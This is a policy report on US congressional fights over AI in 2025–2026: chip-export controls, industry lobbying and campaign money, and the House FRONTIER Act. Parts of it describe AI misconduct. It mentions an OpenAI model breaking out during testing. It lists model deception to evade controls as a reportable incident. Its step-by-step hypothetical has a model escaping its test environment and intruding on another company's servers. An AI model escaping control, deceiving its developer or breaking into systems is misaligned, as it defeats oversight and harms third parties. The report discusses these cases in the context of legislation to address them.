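The Senate kept the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill anyway, and passed the bill in October 2025 by 77 votes to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* notes that the House version had no equivalent, so whether the act became law depended on the members who negotiated the final text.

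By 19 November the White House's legislative office had joined Sacks's campaign. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) put the bill's chances of inclusion at "slim to none". In early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the Capitol that the bill was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Biden administration's chip-export rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Negotiators then left the bill out. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

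Trump had failed to get preemption into the defence bill, but the White House kept GAIN out. Blocking a provision, even one about China that the Senate had already passed, was easier than adding one. Nvidia wanted the same result as the White House, so it is unclear how much the company contributed. House negotiators also had little to give up, since their own bill contained nothing similar.

Opponents of GAIN also made arguments about competition. CSIS objected that it would restrict exports even of chips that posed no threat to national security. Huang argued, and was still arguing a year later, that if Nvidia left China, the Chinese company Huawei would have the market to itself and could use the sales to improve its own chips. He may be right. Export controls slow Chinese developers now but give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. It is hard to say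 which effect will be larger in ten years, so both sides could sincerely claim to be trying to beat China.

That December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

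### The second attempt

Supporters of tighter controls immediately tried again, and on 4 December 2025 Ricketts, Cotton and others introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act. According to Senator Ricketts's office (2025), the bill would have required the commerce secretary to refuse, for at least 30 months, export licences for chips more powerful than those already allowed.

Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced AI OVERWATCH the same month and brought it to a markup on 21 January 2026. The original bill copied the way Congress reviews foreign arms sales. The Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a sale by enacting a joint resolution. The president could usually have protected the sale by vetoing the resolution. Mast said the bill would keep advanced chips away from "Chinese commie spies"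 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026).

Evidence of smuggling helped the bills' sponsors. In March 2026, after a case involving servers made by the American company Super Micro, Banks and Warren, who seldom agree, asked the commerce secretary to pause all active licences for sending advanced Nvidia chips to China and several Southeast Asian countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. That month Mast's committee unanimously approved a House version of Cotton's tracking bill.

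In April Ricketts, Kim and others introduced the MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips. These machines come mostly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The bill would have American officials first negotiate export controls with allied governments. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies.

By mid-July, senators were planning to put AI OVERWATCH, the tracking bill and the MATCH Act into the defence bill for fiscal 2027. A Chinese embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes the most important chipmaking machines.

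American industry also objected. On 3 September a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep the tracking bill out, arguing that even the impression of government control over American technology would make foreign customers distrust it. Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's campaign, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). AI developers buy chips and may gain when Chinese rivals cannot, so one might have expected more of them to support the bills.

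The full defence bill then stalled in the Senate until after the election. By 15 October the House had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), while the Senate's had only got through committee. The House had also passed a separate bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access to advanced chips, because Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad. But its defence bill had no chip provisions comparable to the Senate's (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In mid-October supporters were therefore in much the same position as when they lost in 2025, with the provisions in one chamber's draft, nothing similar in the other's and the industry opposed.

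### The Nvidia affair

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped send restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. The board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to. Huang maintains that he never believed the woman was a spy and that Nvidia obeyed the law.

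The affair also drew attention to the administration's own decisions. On 19 November Mast released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Some of the buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict the overseas data centres that Chinese developers used, which met part of what Congress was asking for.

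Nvidia's opposition weakened considerably. On 30 November it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that tracks the location of its chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, so the announcement undercut one of the main objections to Cotton's bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called the company's new openness to limits a notable shift. The limits would also cost Nvidia less than before, because its revenue from Chinese data centres was already close to zero in August. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

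Republican leaders also became more open to restrictions. The Business Times reported that Johnson saw a growing consensus for them and that Thune called new limits highly probable. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, also wanted chip provisions in the final bill. Politicians of both parties now had a reason to vote against Nvidia that they could easily defend in public.

The affair's effect is hard to separate from that of the election, which came five days after the first report. Democrats won both chambers, so Republicans who expected tighter controls in 2027 had an incentive to write the terms themselves in December. Both probably mattered. The Senate already had texts to add to the defence bill before either event, so the affair made an existing plan more likely to succeed.

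Huang testified to House members behind closed doors on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December. Shortly before the public hearing, the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, approved the inclusion of the three bills in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, who relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Negotiators had made few changes, but some of them matter:

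- AI OVERWATCH would now block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft that made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent.
- The MATCH Act would require foreign equipment makers to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China, where earlier wording would have banned the work outright.
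- The Chip Security Act would leave it to the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or some other form of inventory monitoring.

As of 4 December none of this was law. Leaders had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass it, and the White House could ask for changes, as it had a year earlier. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain this time. He also had less reason to fight the new ban, because he had repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. The ban would write that policy into law and prevent him from reversing it for 18 months.

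### How much the China framing helped

Chip-export bills got much further than catastrophic-risk bills, none of which had cleared a committee. The chip bills won lopsided committee votes, one passed the Senate inside a larger bill, and another passed the House on its own. A bill that restricted American companies could therefore attract large majorities of both parties when its sponsors presented it as a defence against China.

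The chip bills were easier to advance for several other reasons, though. They went mainly to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where Mast could schedule his own bill, and the Senate Banking Committee, so Cruz did not control them. The Commerce Department already licensed chip exports, so Congress only had to change the terms, whereas a testing law needs a new programme with new staff. States do not license exports to China, so the chip bills avoided the dispute over preemption, which Cruz had raised when he stopped a Democratic testing bill on 29 September.

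The defeat of GAIN is the strongest evidence against treating fear of China as the main obstacle to AI legislation. Fear of China was a reason to pass GAIN, yet the bill failed once the White House and the company it affected most opposed it. The administration cited competition with China when it opposed burdens on AI developers, then allowed chip sales to Chinese companies. It consistently held that American companies should be free to sell their products, and believed this would also beat China. Fear of losing the race probably did persuade some members to oppose safety rules, but the administration's reluctance to restrict American companies explains its choices better.

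Trump could still support bipartisan legislation that he saw as helping in the race. On 3 December he signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which he described as a way to compete with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law requires new data centres to have plans to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own power sources, but it gives the industry faster construction in return. A testing law would offer AI companies no comparable benefit unless Congress combined it with something they wanted, such as preemption.

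The Nvidia affair and the Hugging Face breach both made members of Congress want to act, but only the Nvidia affair came close to producing a law within weeks. The chip bills' sponsors had spent most of a year in committee and had agreed texts ready to add to a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. The sponsors of the catastrophic-risk bills had no agreed text ready when the breach became public in July.

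## Industry lobbying and campaign money, August 2025 to November 2026

Nvidia's campaign against chip limits was part of a wider effort by AI companies to influence Congress. Companies paid lobbyists to meet members, aides and officials. They, their executives and their investors also gave money to super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. If this money stalled the catastrophic-risk bills, it should have visibly changed what Congress did, and the bills should have advanced once leading developers asked for rules in September 2026.

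### Spending on lobbyists

Companies must disclose each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each subject or which side they take.

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spent far less, but their spending grew quickly. Anthropic's rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic had spent more that year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

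The table shows quarterly totals in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A dash marks a quarter that these reports don't cover.

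| Company | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.4 | – | – | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, spent $790,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios (2025). Its influence probably went beyond that spending. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called the firm before anyone else on the outside about moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

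These totals are a poor measure of lobbying on catastrophic risk. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. Anthropic's spending rose while it was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and again when the Commerce Department restricted access to them. The totals also vary by source. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, gives a combined figure of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026, while the figures in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

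In that quarter OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying subjects included the AI provisions of KOSA and the chip limits in the AI OVERWATCH Act. Both companies were therefore discussing federal rules with Congress, though lobbying on "safety oversight" could mean supporting a rule or trying to weaken it.

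Lobbyists had access to Congress. Issue One (2026), a campaign-finance reform group, counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. Some of the aides worked for members with leading roles on AI legislation. Such a trip could influence how aides draft a bill, or it could simply teach them how the technology works.

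### Two rival campaign networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million promised by backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. It copied Fairshake, a crypto-industry super PAC, and worked through two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A third affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, ran issue campaigns and did not have to disclose its donors.

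The main committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. Nearly all of it came from Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed about $75 million raised by the end of March. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists almost the same total for the whole election cycle, so new donations to the committee seem to have nearly stopped after March. The network had announced more than $140 million in all, but outsiders can't fully check that figure because part of the network does not disclose its donors.

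Citation Needed counted $37.3 million in direct spending by the network for or against candidates, across 50 races. About half supported Republicans and just over a quarter supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million was spent against Democrats, and none was spent against Republicans. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put the network's spending at $54 million or more, which probably includes other costs.

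Meta ran a separate operation, much of it aimed at the states, where it committed $65 million to elections, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta had also given tens of millions of dollars to American Edge, a lobbying group that does not disclose all its donors. In 2025 American Edge said it was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium on state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

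Public First campaigned for stricter rules. Its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted its contribution to policy education. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, which exceeds Leading the Future's known total.

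Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more accountability for AI companies, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Public First figures contradict him on campaign spending. His claim is stronger for lobbying, where Meta and Google far outspent Anthropic, though the disclosures don't show how much of their money went towards resisting safety rules.

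### The contests and their results

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York legislature, designed the state's law on advanced AI and then ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Many things besides AI decide a primary, so his defeat does not show that voters disliked his law.

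Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and ruled out further gifts.

The table lists the best-documented contests, with figures from NDTV Profit, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

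| Candidate and contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat), New York House primary | Leading the Future, $8 million against; Public First, $15 million for | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat), North Carolina House primary | Public First, more than $1.6 million for | Won |
| Scott Wiener (Democrat), California House | Public First, $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
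| Manny Rutinel (Democrat), Colorado House | Public First, for | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Florida House | Leading the Future, more than $300,000 for, in the primary | Won |
| Darline Graham (Republican), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an allied committee, about $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Montana) and Lori Buckhout (North Carolina), Republicans | Leading the Future, more than $500,000 for the two | Both lost |

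Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races for Congress, with two others still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the figures, while Public First's won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's win rate overstates its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, says crypto groups use the same "back the winners" strategy because easy victories make them look powerful. She found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races went to losers. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described AI groups changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. According to a summary of his analysis in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

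Candidates backed by the industry did not always adopt its positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida but supported state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, did stress American innovation and competitiveness, but he may well have held those views already.

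A super PAC can also influence members it never attacks, if they fear being next. Some members may have stayed silent out of fear after Bores's defeat, but he was not a member of Congress, and almost all of the network's reported attack money went against him. Warner, Lieu and Moran all introduced bills on frontier models the month after he lost. By election day, siding with the industry may have been the greater electoral risk, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

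### What the companies asked for

Nearly all the companies that lobbied on AI accepted some kind of law, but they wanted different ones. The 2025 moratorium came closest to a demand for no rules because it included no federal standard. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* described the moratorium as a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption in their submissions on federal AI policy that year, according to Obsolete, and Amazon complained about a patchwork of state laws without explicitly asking Congress to override them.

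After the moratorium failed, Leading the Future campaigned for one federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Such a framework could impose tough tests or require very little. Citation Needed describes the network's purpose as preventing stricter regulation, and its donors had an obvious interest in the weaker version.

In 2026, OpenAI shifted to urging Congress to build on existing state measures, including a relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported, according to Semafor. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism". One person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were getting ahead of federal preemption and that Trump's executive order had not achieved what many companies hoped for. State legislatures may have influenced OpenAI's shift more than Congress did.

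OpenAI was now prepared to treat a strong state law as a national model, while its president, Brockman, had helped pay for the campaign against the author of New York's law. Brockman gave as an individual, but members of Congress had reason to be confused about what OpenAI wanted.

### The September appeal and Vance's reply

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. That weekend Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI backed a slower pace of development. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. A company could bring in outside evaluators without Congress, but coordinating the pace might need Congress's help, because competitors who agree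 to slow down risk breaking antitrust law.

On 14 September, Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and said it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) also reported Trump's reply the same day, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

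Vance did not say what hidden aim he suspected. The usual worry is that large companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. This is less of a concern with the AI Kill Switch Act, because its cost and revenue thresholds would generally exempt small companies. There is more reason to worry if the companies' real aim was to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one, or to obtain antitrust protection. His suspicion was therefore a good reason to read any industry proposal carefully, but not to reject a bill that members of Congress had written themselves.

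Some critics on the left were equally distrustful. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Common Dreams that Congress should act but shouldn't "just do whatever the AI bros tell them to". Greer wanted Congress to take advice from independent experts and affected communities. Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers and that regulation should be a partnership with them. Lieu answered that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aeroplanes.

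### Did lobbying change a text, a referral or a vote?

The moratorium is the strongest case for industry influence on a federal bill, since it gave Meta and Andreessen Horowitz what they wanted. But Cruz and other Republicans had their own reasons for supporting it, and no public evidence shows that a company wrote the provision. Lobbying may have helped get the moratorium into the bill, but the Senate removed it despite American Edge's advertisements.

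The industry kept pushing for preemption of state AI laws. In the first quarter of 2026 the American Innovators Network, a group that includes Andreessen Horowitz, paid a lobbying firm $10,000 to work on the issue, according to the watchdog Revolving Door Project. In June, Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Blackburn was in talks with the White House about pairing preemption with child-safety bills. Those talks also failed to produce a law, so the industry had no more success with the demand it pressed hardest than supporters of the safety bills had with theirs.

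Outside Congress, a White House request did change an AI safety bill. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, told a committee that his bill on safety and transparency rules for AI companies "was amended at the suggestion of the White House". A phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill. The article doesn't show that any company had asked the White House to call, but Andreessen Horowitz's close contact with White House officials makes that possible. Such contact could also influence a bill without appearing in any lobbying disclosure about that bill.

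The evidence on the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan points to a wider set of influences. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the June 2026 draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the rewritten bill, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it. A sponsor has more reason to credit those groups than to thank lobbyists, so his statement does not rule out industry influence.

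No known evidence suggests that a company changed the referral of a catastrophic-risk bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's subject is enough to explain why it went to Cruz's committee. No committee has voted on any of these bills, so there are no recorded votes to compare with donations. Nvidia's fight against the GAIN AI Act is the clearest case of a company getting the result it wanted in Congress, but the White House also opposed the act.

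This lack of evidence does less to rule out industry influence than it seems to. Lobbying against a bill works best when a committee chair never schedules it, and no record would show whether a call from a company influenced that choice. NDTV Profit argues more generally that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass one.

### Why bills still stalled after developers asked for rules

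The leading developers appeared open to legislation by September 2026, but that was not enough to secure a bipartisan bill that month. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By 29 September their talks had stalled.

One reason is that the companies had endorsed national rules in principle, which left senators to agree on the text. OpenAI's call for national rules did not settle what would happen to state laws, on which Cruz and most Democrats disagreed. A company asking for a national standard might also be satisfied with much weaker rules than Democrats wanted in return for preemption.

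The industry had not united behind the request either. Meta still spent the most on lobbying, and Leading the Future said after the election that it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign. A Republican senator who voted for a testing law in September could not assume that every AI company would approve.

The developers also had little influence over the Republicans whose support they needed. Trump and Vance were suspicious of the appeal, and Anthropic, the company most closely associated with safety rules, had spent much of the year in disputes with the administration. Its support could have hurt a bill among members loyal to Trump. Johnson was willing to defer to the industry's expertise, but he cited that expertise as a reason for Congress to wait, even though leading developers were asking it to act.

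Lobbyists on the other side had not expected a law in 2026. Bruce Mehlman, whose firm represents Andreessen Horowitz's management company, welcomed the White House framework in March, but he told Bloomberg Government in *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work* that "tiny margins, minimal trust, and imminent elections" made legislating extremely hard. When OpenAI made its appeal, the election was eight weeks away and senators had about three weeks left before recess.

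## The FRONTIER Act and the House, April to November 2026

When the leading developers asked for rules in September 2026, the House already had a detailed set in committee, and Cruz had no say over it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles many of the issues that Cruz's committee handles in the Senate, and its chair, Guthrie, had got the KIDS Act through the House in June. If Cruz was the main reason Congress passed nothing on catastrophic risk, the House bills should have got further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill did.

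### The April package

Lieu and Obernolte began with what the parties already agreed on. On 27 April they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) described as combining more than 20 earlier proposals with the recommendations of their House task force. The task force had 24 members from 20 committees and had consulted more than 100 experts, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The package would fund research and AI education, raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and support whistleblowers. It would also advance testing frameworks and safety standards, which companies would not have to follow.

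CNA reported that the sponsors left out more divisive questions, such as how companies use AI in housing and employment decisions. "It is not designed to be controversial," Lieu said in May, according to his office's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

There is no sign that a committee voted on the package. Some of its pieces may have been among the 11 AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in July, but those bills then waited for floor time. By the autumn, the package had therefore done little better than more contentious bills, even though Lieu and Obernolte had designed it to avoid controversy. This supports the explanation that the bills stalled because of the ordinary difficulty of passing legislation, although leaders may also have felt no urgency about a bill that required so little.

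### From the June draft to the July bill

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before introducing a bill. It ran to 269 pages, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft covered the workforce, education, research and international cooperation as well as catastrophic risk, so it gave many groups something to object to. The Washington Examiner still called it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

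Some of the sharpest criticism came from Lieu, Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chair the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. They announced the same day that they did not support the draft as it stood, writing in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu had partnered with Obernolte on the April package less than six weeks earlier.

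On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* noted that the bill contained only one part of the June draft.

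OpenAI's disclosure came that same week. Houchin called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The sponsors had also shortened the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

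### Who would have to do what

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards it. It groups developers by money, measured over the previous three years and including affiliated companies. Each group must also meet the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
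|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
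| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verifier |

A company moves to a higher group only if it meets both financial thresholds. A laboratory that had raised billions but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest group however much it spent, and would not need a safety framework. Franklin praised the thresholds for sparing start-ups, but they would also exempt a well-funded start-up that never released its most dangerous model.

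The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

A safety framework would set out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects its model weights and how it decides whether to release or use a model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements within 180 days. The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. The verifier, which only the largest companies would need, would judge whether the framework was good enough and report to the company and the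 under secretary at least every six months.

The verifier would accept a company's precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that could promise larger benefits could run larger risks. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass killing, and there is no established method for doing that. The bill lets each verifier set the method in its plan, subject to the under secretary's approval.

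Verification might also never start, because the duty begins a year after the under secretary first licenses a verifier that has room for clients, and an administration could choose to license none. Few organisations are likely to qualify, because a verifier must have expert staff and be independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether enough verifiers existed.

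The under secretary could raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Internal use matters because the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own tests.

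The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models that the company trained largely on the original model's outputs.

A company could ask the department for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final one replaced it, so a developer might lose weeks of sales before a judge saw the case. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

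In exchange, developers would get a guarantee that these orders are the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's new models in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give a company in that position deadlines, a hearing and a written reason, but the government could still act on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign buyer.

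### An incident, step by step

Suppose the bill is law, its rules are in force, and a very large developer is testing a new model. The model gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company's servers. By 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028, the developer's engineers know enough to reasonably believe this has happened.

The developer must first decide whether it has a "critical safety incident". The bill lists four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but a model escaping is an obvious example. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test the developer designed to provoke it, but there is no such exception for loss of control. The table shows one possible course of events after this decision.

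| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 March | If the incident puts lives at imminent risk, the developer must have told law enforcement (24 hours) |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | Deadline for a confidential report to the under secretary (72 hours) |
| 5 March | The verifier concludes that its last favourable assessment no longer holds and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 8 March | Deadline for the verifier to refer the matter to the commerce secretary (72 hours) |
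| 10 March | The secretary issues a provisional order stopping all internal use of the model |
| 12 March | The verifier sends the developer and the under secretary a supplemental report (7 days) |
| 13 March | Deadline for the secretary to send the order to Congress (3 days) |
| 15 March | The developer asks for a hearing, five days before its right to do so expires |
| 2 April | Deadline for the developer to tell the under secretary what it is fixing, with the verifier's opinion of the fixes (21 days after the supplemental report) |
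| 14 April | Deadline for the secretary's decision on the hearing (30 days) |
| 17 April | Having ruled against the developer, the secretary issues a final order, four days before the provisional one would lapse |
| 16 July | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it (90 days) |

The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that filed its first report ten days late could owe up to $10 million. Defying the secretary's order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison. If the developer fixed the problem in May, it could apply to have the order lifted and would be entitled to an answer within 14 days.

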